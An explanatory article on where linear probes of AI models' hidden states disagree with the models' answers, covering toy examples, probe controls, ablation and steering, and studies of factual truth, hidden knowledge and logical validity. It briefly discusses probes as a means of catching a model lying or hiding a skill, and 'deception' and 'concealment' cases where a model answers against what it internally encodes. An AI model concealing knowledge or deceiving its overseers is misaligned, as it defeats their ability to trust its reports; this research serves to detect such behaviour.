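# Where linearly decodable knowledge and behavioral competence come apart in AI models

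## What a linear probe measures and how it is compared with behavior

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers an AI model computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds internally, regardless of its answer. Probe results often agree with the model's behavior, but a probe can separate true statements from false ones while the model calls them all true, or a model can play a board game well while a probe finds little information about the board. These mismatches matter because safety researchers hope to use probes to catch a model lying or hiding a dangerous skill without relying on what the model says.

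### From text to answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer adds two things to the list at every position (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, describes this design in full). An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network transforms the result at each position separately. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Because layers add to the list and need not erase anything, information an early layer adds can remain through the last layer, even if no later layer uses it.

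After the last layer comes the readout. It holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the final hidden state by each row gives each possible next token a score, its logit. In the simplest setting the model emits the token with the highest score. For a yes-or-no question only two rows matter, and the difference between their scores is the logit margin:

m = u·h

Here h is the final hidden state and u is the YES row minus the NO row. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that if the model may answer only YES or NO, its answer depends only on the sign of m. A model that writes freely might not produce either word.

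### The probe and its score

For a property with two values, the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that, say, the statement is true. To train the probe, researchers run the model on labeled statements and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then adjust the weights and the constant, leaving the model unchanged, until the probability is high for true statements and low for false ones. They score the probe on statements not used in training. For a quantity such as latitude, they fit a linear regression instead and usually report R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the predictions account for.

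A probe's measured accuracy depends on how new the test items are. Villuri and colleagues used logic problems built on 30 proof structures. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because trying every layer on the test items and reporting the best result overstates the probe's accuracy.

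Many papers in this literature report AUROC alongside accuracy or instead of it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change AUROC, so a detector can have an AUROC of 1 and still give every item the same verdict if its threshold is in the wrong place.

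The cleanest way to compare a probe with behavior is to take both measurements from the same run of the model. If the two measurements used different prompts, a gap between them might come from the prompts. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests whether models can tell cause from effect, applies a probe to the hidden state and uses the model's own readout from the same run to get the ordinary Yes or No answer.

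### Three mismatches in a two-number model

A toy model shows how a probe's accuracy and a model's behavior can differ. Each hidden state consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. x1 is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, while x2 records something irrelevant, such as whether the sentence is long. A probe that puts all its weight on x1 is always right. The model's answers depend on its own readout of the hidden state, and two examples of bad readouts follow.

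| Hidden state (x1, x2) | Statement | Answer if m = x1 + 5 | Answer if m = x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | true | m = 6, YES | m = +1, YES |
| (+1, −1) | true | m = 6, YES | m = −1, NO |
| (−1, +1) | false | m = 4, YES | m = +1, YES |
| (−1, −1) | false | m = 4, YES | m = −1, NO |

Both models are right half the time, which is chance, and both are cases of *decodable without competence*, meaning that the probe reads the property but the model fails the task that needs it. They fail for different reasons. The first readout always gives true statements a higher margin than false ones, so its AUROC is 1, but an offset of 5 puts every margin above the decision threshold. Subtracting 5 repairs the model completely. (In a real model, such an offset can come from whatever part of the hidden state stays the same across questions.) The second readout points in the wrong direction, so its margin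 has an AUROC of 0.5 and no choice of threshold will help. Villuri and colleagues call the first fault miscalibration, which they also measured in real models, and the second misalignment or concealment. If neither the probe nor the margin beats chance, they call this absence.

The second readout also illustrates *decodable without use*. Flipping x1 from +1 to −1 in any row reverses the probe's output but leaves the model's answer unchanged. This can happen even when the model answers correctly. If x2 were a second copy of the truth value, the readout m = x2 would always be right, and flipping x1 would still not change the answer.

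For *competence without decodability*, change the task. Let the correct answer be YES when x1 and x2 match and NO when they differ, so that the label is the sign of x1·x2. One nonlinear layer solves this by computing

m = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2) − 1

which is +1 when the two numbers match and −1 when they don't. A linear probe on x1 and x2 gets nowhere. Flipping both signs leaves the label alone but reverses the weighted sum, so whatever weights the probe has, it ranks a matching pair above a differing one exactly half the time. Standard training ends with both weights at zero, p = 0.5 for every state and 50% accuracy. (A line placed by hand to cut off one corner would get three of the four combinations right, but its AUROC would still be 0.5.)

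One layer later, the same probe would score 100%, because m is by then a single number that it can decode. Whenever a model gives a correct one-word answer, a linear rule can decode that answer from the final hidden state, because the model's readout is itself a linear rule. A claim of competence without decodability must therefore concern earlier layers, or information the task needs other than the answer, such as the positions of pieces on a board.

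Real models have a mix of these faults, and researchers can measure how much each contributes. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, did this for models that classify the emotion in a speech recording as one of four options. They compared four ways of getting an answer: the word the model produced, the option with the highest logit, a trained linear rule over the option logits, and a probe on the whole hidden state. Across five systems and two sets of recordings, the models' own answers were right 47.4% of the time on average and the probe was right 75.2% of the time. The gap was widest in relative terms for Phi-4-MM on the CREMA-D recordings, where the model's answers were 27.9% accurate, barely better than guessing. The best rule over its option logits reached 35.4%, and the probe reached 72.2%. Most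 of the information this model's answers lacked was therefore missing from its option logits too, so the model resembles the second toy readout more than the first.

### Why a high score can mislead

All of this takes the probe's score at face value. There are at least three reasons not to.

A probe that predicts labels accurately may have learned the task itself. A hidden state usually reveals which word the model is processing, and a probe with enough capacity can memorize a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and training a probe to predict the random tags. They subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags and called the difference selectivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2%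 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one was much better at memorizing random tags. The linear probe's 71.2% shows that linear probes can memorize many labels too.

Some researchers criticize Hewitt and Liang's use of random tags as a control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that only the probe can supply the random tags, but hidden states also contain information about them when each tag depends on the word, because hidden states encode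 the word.

Newer controls instead test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform this control in all 50 cases. Their AUROC is higher by 0.263 on average with Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

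The label may also be easy to guess from the input text, with no model involved. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, for instance counts of letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input, and the distance between the two is the headroom. The number to report is then

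(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Correcting for what the text alone predicts can make a large difference. Earlier work found that the Llama-2 model family encodes the coordinates of places. Letter sequences in the names alone predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, presumably because place names follow regional languages, but the published probes still close 63–77% of the gap between that and a perfect score. For places within New York City, letter sequences reach 0.33 and the published probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes give no evidence of a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status reach 94–98% accuracy, but word counts from the same conversations predict these traits with 92–98% accuracy. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the traits.

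The evidence that truth probes detect more than wording varies by test. On datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, wording alone predicts the label with 97–99% accuracy. But when Garg trained the word-count baseline on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes, transferred the same way, reached 97%. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which is much stronger evidence than a high score within one dataset. Garg also reanalyzed probes of a model that plays the board game Othello, with mixed results.

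The floor-and-ceiling method can also show that a probe's score fell because the data became less informative, not because the model extracted less of what was available. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several simulated studies, then made the studies noisier. The R² of a probe for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The floor and ceiling can be inaccurate, however. For the published language-model probes, Garg had no estimate of the ceiling and set it to 1, and a richer description of the text could raise any of the floors.

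Another model can also provide a baseline for a probe's score. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that predicted which prompts would lead it into an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses scored 0.72. Ambiguous prompts tended to trigger the behavior, and even a small model represents ambiguity, which a probe can use to predict the behavior. The larger model's score was about 14 points higher, and some of that difference may only mean that it represents the same prompt in more detail.

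A probe also trains on hundreds or thousands of examples of the task it is tested on, each labeled with the correct answer, whereas the model gets only a prompt. When the probe scores 90% and the model 60%, part of the difference may come from that training. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) therefore treats a probe trained on labels as the upper limit for methods that don't use them. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), probes trained on human ratings often matched the raters better than probes trained without ratings. They also beat fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, on judgments of text quality and common-sense reasoning when both methods used the same number of labels.

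The logit margin is a fairer comparison for the probe than the printed answer, since the margin needs no labels. If it ranks the items as well as the probe does, the model's scores already contained what the probe found. Peng and Nuchged also used unlabeled recordings to estimate each model's overall bias toward particular emotions, then adjusted the option scores to cancel it. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of system and recordings. This correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were in those recordings, but the improvement shows that part of the gap between the probe and the printed answers was not due to the probe's training.

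### What a limited observer can predict

Suppose a probe passes all these checks. What has it shown? "The hidden state contains the information" is too weak a claim to be interesting. In most cases the input text determines the label too, and nobody would say that a sentence on a page knows whether it is true. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a better definition, which depends on who is looking. Fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average error, measured as −log of the probability assigned to the correct label, that a member of V can reach without seeing the data X, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest it can reach with X. The usable information is the improvement:

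I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ greatly. For example, an intercepted message in code can have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it.

In the toy task where x1 and x2 must match, the hidden state determines the answer, so an unlimited observer gets one full bit from it, while a linear observer gets zero. After the nonlinear layer, the linear observer also gets the full bit. The layer has created usable information, although processing cannot increase Shannon information. Creating usable information is a large part of what a neural network's layers are for. Villuri and colleagues base their definitions on the same idea. A model *knows* a label to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the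 hidden state, and *expresses* it to the degree that someone can predict it from the answer. Under these definitions, it is unsurprising for a model to know more than it expresses, because the answer comes from the margin and the margin from the hidden state, and each step can lose information but not add any.

One reason to use a linear probe is that a very powerful probe finds too much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which shows that, under mild conditions and with no limit on how complicated the translation may be, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Linearity rules out such contrived translations. It is also a reasonable guess about what later parts of the network can easily pick up, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby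 and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, among them models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A low probe score therefore does not show that the information is missing. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) goes too far in calling decodability necessary for a causal role, at least where it measures decodability with a linear probe, because in the matching task the pair (x1, x2) causes every answer and yet a linear probe scores 50%.

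### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Probe accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output.

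They can remove something. Ablation deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w

If deleting a direction makes the model fail the task, that direction probably mattered, provided that deleting a random direction does less harm. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still have been using the deleted direction. Suppose x1 and x2 both hold the truth value and the readout is m = x1 + x2. Deleting x1 leaves the answers correct because x2 still holds the truth value, even though the model was using x1 before the deletion.

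*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses ablation to test a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after splitting the hidden state into many separate features. The features that best matched the probe's weights and the features that most affected the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for the same number of random features. The probe therefore picked up some features that affected the model's answers, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect on them.

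Swapping is a more specific test because researchers can predict what the new answer should be. They run the model on two inputs that differ in the property, copy part of the hidden state from one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver), and check whether the receiver's answer changes to match the donor's. Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of one speaker reading one sentence with different emotions. Among the directions outside the readout, they swapped those from which emotion was easiest to decode, and compared the effect with that of swapping random directions. The answers usually hardly changed. They also swapped the entire hidden state to confirm that a change at that layer could affect the answer, since otherwise a null result might mean only that the experiment didn't work.

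*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a planned intervention on models that reason in writing. The intervention failed a preset check of its apparatus, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it in either direction. In a follow-up, swapping a state often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper labels this result exploratory and does not treat it as proof that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

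Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state, at a strength α that the experimenter picks:

h′ = h + αv

In the toy model that always answers YES, adding (−5, 0) to every hidden state cancels the offset and raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction in ordinary operation, because adding a large enough vector produces hidden states that no real input would. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. A mathematical result unifies the two, but it covers only the last layer, and most probing and steering is done in earlier layers.

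## Factual truth: probes that beat the model's own answers

Much of the research on probes that outperform the models they read concerns simple questions of fact. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, studied LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with several true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and trained linear probes to tell the true pairs from the false ones. Each probe read the output of one attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within an attention step. Many heads gave results no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. Li and colleagues put the difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers at 40 percentage points. (Elsewhere in the paper they report that 31.6%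 of the written answers were true, which would make the difference about 52 points.)

This comparison favors the probe. The probe only has to classify a finished answer, where guessing is right about half the time, while the model has to write a true answer. Li and colleagues also split the question-answer pairs at random, so the training pairs could include other answers to the questions in the test pairs.

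They then tried to close the gap by steering. They took the heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generated each token, pushed each head's output along the line from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. With 5% of the questions used to fit the method, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. But putting example questions and answers in the prompt, which requires no access to the hidden states, gave 49.5%. Steering helped Alpaca more. On a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative, this version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions went from 32.5% to 65.1%. Pushing too hard mostly produced "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. The direction of the push also affected the combined score, which for LLaMA-7B was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% when pushed along the probe's weights and 42.3% along the line between the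 averages.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked at individual disagreements between probe and model. In their example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. (Sting is a singer whose band was called the Police.) A linear probe that reads the hidden state after the question and the answer "yes" gives a 0.9 probability that the answer is incorrect.

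The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on all three datasets tested. Its lead was about one point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and three to five points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the lead was 12 points for GPT2-XL and 21 for GPT-J.

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model each were. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the model do well on different questions, so one is confidently right where the other is uncertain. In *deception*, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They took that last label from earlier work and attribute no intent to the models.

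Confabulation and heterogeneity account for most of the disagreement. The paper charts the shares for each model and dataset but gives no overall split. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced a notable number of "deception" cases, but the probe also made many errors there, and the models scored 50–51%, which is about chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and suspect that a better one would change the CREAK results in particular, so at least some of the apparent deception may come from a poorly worded prompt.

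Two further results count against treating the probe as the true measure of the model's knowledge. First, a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On SciQ, GPT-J scored 84.1%, its probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%, so the model's answers contained information the probe had missed. Second, part of the probe's lead came from being trained on the task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its own answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though they trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

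### Ranking every candidate answer

A probe that labels single answers true or false may only be detecting that the model is unsure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test, in which the probe must rank the right answers to a question above the wrong answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

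K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities. The three external scores tested were the probability that the model generates the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked to check a proposed answer. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a higher average K than any external one, by a statistically significant margin.

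One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Google's Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
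| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. When the model checks the answers, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong ones, and its tie with "BMW Group" doesn't count. "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. But K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe's highest score is 0.465, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers.

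The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it never came up. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave the highest K. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40% (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The lead was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%.

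Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk that the probe had learned these facts during its own training by using different people and things in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the same question–answer pairs, without the model's later layers. These classifiers scored about 50% on balanced test pairs, against 64% for the probe. This comparison matters because Villuri and colleagues found that a few features of the visible answer text can sometimes perform as well as a probe.

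The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. The model's own check was the best of them in every setting. A better way of asking might improve that check and narrow the gap, while a better probe might widen it, so the 40% figure is specific to these scoring methods.

The most surprising result is that the probe sometimes picked out correct answers that the models almost never give. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had come up and that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck can explain some of these cases, since a random ranking with only four wrong candidates,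 as in the Volvo example, puts the correct answer first one time in five. But luck should explain few of the cases among the spouse questions, where the paper's counts work out to more than 200 distinct answers per question.

The practical gain was much smaller than the gap in K suggests. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, although picking a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have reached 44.3%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer wherever it was missing, the probe's top-scored answer was right 32.0% of the time.

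The probe reads the hidden state after the candidate answer is already in the text. Its success shows that the hidden state differs depending on whether the model has just read "Volvo Buses" or "BMW". That is closer to recognizing an answer than to recalling it, and it doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was decodable when the model was about to reply.

### Two probes on one multiple-choice question

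In a multiple-choice question the model, too, has the right answer in front of it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of such questions. The *knowledge probe* predicts the correct option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option that the model will choose. They then built an intervention, KAPPA, that changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe gives each option the score that the knowledge probe gave it:

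h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here k and p are the knowledge and prediction probes' lists of scores, and the columns of W are the prediction probe's weights, one column per option. The full version also handles the probes' constants. This is the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. Suppose the prediction probe scores options A and B at 2 and 0, while the knowledge probe scores them at 0 and 1.5. KAPPA moves the hidden state until the prediction probe's scores are also 0 and 1.5, and the model should then choose B. The change depends on the scores, so it differs from question to question, unlike in Li and colleagues' method.

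The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA), age stereotypes (BBQ-Age) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The KAPPA column shows the best of three versions, which change one, three or six layers.

| Benchmark | Model | Own answers | Knowledge probe | With KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
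| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BBQ-Age | Llama | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen | 83.2 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 47.8 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

On two benchmarks of plain knowledge, ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU (a broad exam), the knowledge probe was at most 0.2 points better than either model. Llama got 45.3% of those MMLU questions wrong, but the probe's answer differed from Llama's on only 8.9% of all of them. The probe therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least four in five of the questions Llama got wrong.

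Park and colleagues suspect that the gaps are so large on TruthfulQA and BBQ because the models give definite answers too readily. On many BBQ questions, the right choice is that the text doesn't give the answer. The design of the benchmarks suggests a second reason. Both systematically tempt models into certain kinds of wrong answer, and the probe can learn from its training examples which kind is counted as correct. Consistent with this, directions learned on one benchmark usually helped little on another, with some exceptions among similar benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age.

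KAPPA's gains show that the prediction probe's directions influence the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model had knowledge it wasn't using, because the correction comes from the knowledge probe, which learned from the correct answers. Scores k from any accurate classifier, even one that read a different model's activations, would probably raise the model's accuracy similarly. The effect shrank when Qwen wrote its answers freely. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

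In conference slides, Park and colleagues add that the two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular in later layers, and that the misalignment correlates strongly with the gap across eight benchmarks (rank correlation 0.976). They call this separation the structural driver of the gap. But randomly chosen directions would be about as close to perpendicular, and a correlation over eight benchmarks can't show which causes which.

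### Facts that models store but don't recall

Gekhman and colleagues found large gaps on factual questions, but Park and colleagues found almost none. Their question formats may explain much of this difference, because a multiple-choice question requires the model only to recognize the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, measured, without probes, the difference between recognizing and recalling a fact.

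The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were then near the frontier, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing piece when given the original article up to that point, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question after the passage. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage. Two ask in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts are right.

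GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Even when they could reason before answering, they failed on 11–12%. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

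The definitions create some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Results on the same fact are surely not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but the headline numbers still shouldn't be read as the share of errors that better recall would fix.

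The comparison between directions is more convincing because it uses the same number of questions each way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. So these models can often recognize an answer that they fail to produce. Reasoning before answering also helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they encoded but didn't directly know, but at most about 20% of those they didn't encode. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) concludes that further progress on factual accuracy may depend less on larger models and more on better use of what models already store.

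This method works on models whose weights are secret, and because the model itself produces the fact, a trained probe can't have supplied it. However, the passage may help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that were easy to guess. They also chose Wikipedia on the assumption that models probably trained on it. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes both behavioral and probing studies for rarely checking what a model saw in training.

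A behavioral test also can't show where the failure occurs. A fact stored in a model's weights may never reach the hidden state when the model is asked the plain question, or it may reach the hidden state but not appear in the answer. Calderon and colleagues would count both as recall failures, but a probe on the failing run could find the fact only in the second case. They suggest that some "hidden knowledge" is knowledge that the right context would bring out. This is plausible for Gekhman and colleagues' results, where the candidate answer provides part of that context.

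### Does the model know what the probe reads?

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the probe's success often has a more mundane explanation than hidden knowledge in the model.

The probe may be detecting that the model is guessing. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. They sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject of the sentence and measuring how much the model's output changed. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it may have nothing stored about her, and the block changes little. If it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it is drawing on a strong association with Obama, but the wrong one.

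Detectors separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. For errors based on a strong association, the range was 0.48–0.69, which at the low end is no better than chance. The hidden states mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the answer was true. A probe can correctly reject "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace even if the model has no information about where Johnston was born. Gekhman and colleagues raise the same concern about classifying single answers, which is one reason they rank all the answers to a question. Associated errors made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, so they may be more common in everyday use than in a random sample of facts.

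A probe can also succeed by detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual ones, so this comparison could miss information specific to one model. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This suggests that the hidden states contain some private information about facts, but that it accounts for only a small part of the probes' accuracy. Ranking answers to the same question keeps a probe from relying on difficulty, which is the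 same for every answer.

A probe that tracks truth may do so only for familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, negated them, changed their word order or translated them, and trained new probes on each version. On simple statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but this fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. Probes also declined on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The model's own true-or-false judgments declined faster than either kind of probe tested, so odd phrasing can widen the gap between probe and answer while making both worse.

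## Logical validity: a correct verdict lost before the answer

Logic problems avoid some of the trouble with factual questions, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on which facts a model has stored. If the model must answer in one word, researchers can also track the verdict from the hidden state to the answer. Villuri and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They gave it 1,200 problems, half of them with valid conclusions, and it answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.96 on proof structures that were not in the probe's training data.

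### The problems and the baselines

Each problem consisted of some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the task was to decide whether the conclusion followed. The 30 proof structures were each written in 20 topics, which gave 600 valid conclusions. For each one, a language model wrote a *foil*, a conclusion with a single change in meaning that meant it no longer followed. Most foils (527) turned a positive claim into a negative one or the reverse. Others replaced one named thing with another or swapped parts of the sentence. For example, one valid conclusion was "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested", and its foil swapped "application" and "module".

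Villuri and colleagues used fixed rules to make another 503 foils, in case the first set carried some trace of the model that wrote it. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too, and it kept answering YES when the prompt reversed the order of the two options. When the researchers negated the question, so that YES became the right answer for foils, accuracy fell to 38%. The model gave few NO answers, and most of them were on foils, where NO was now wrong.

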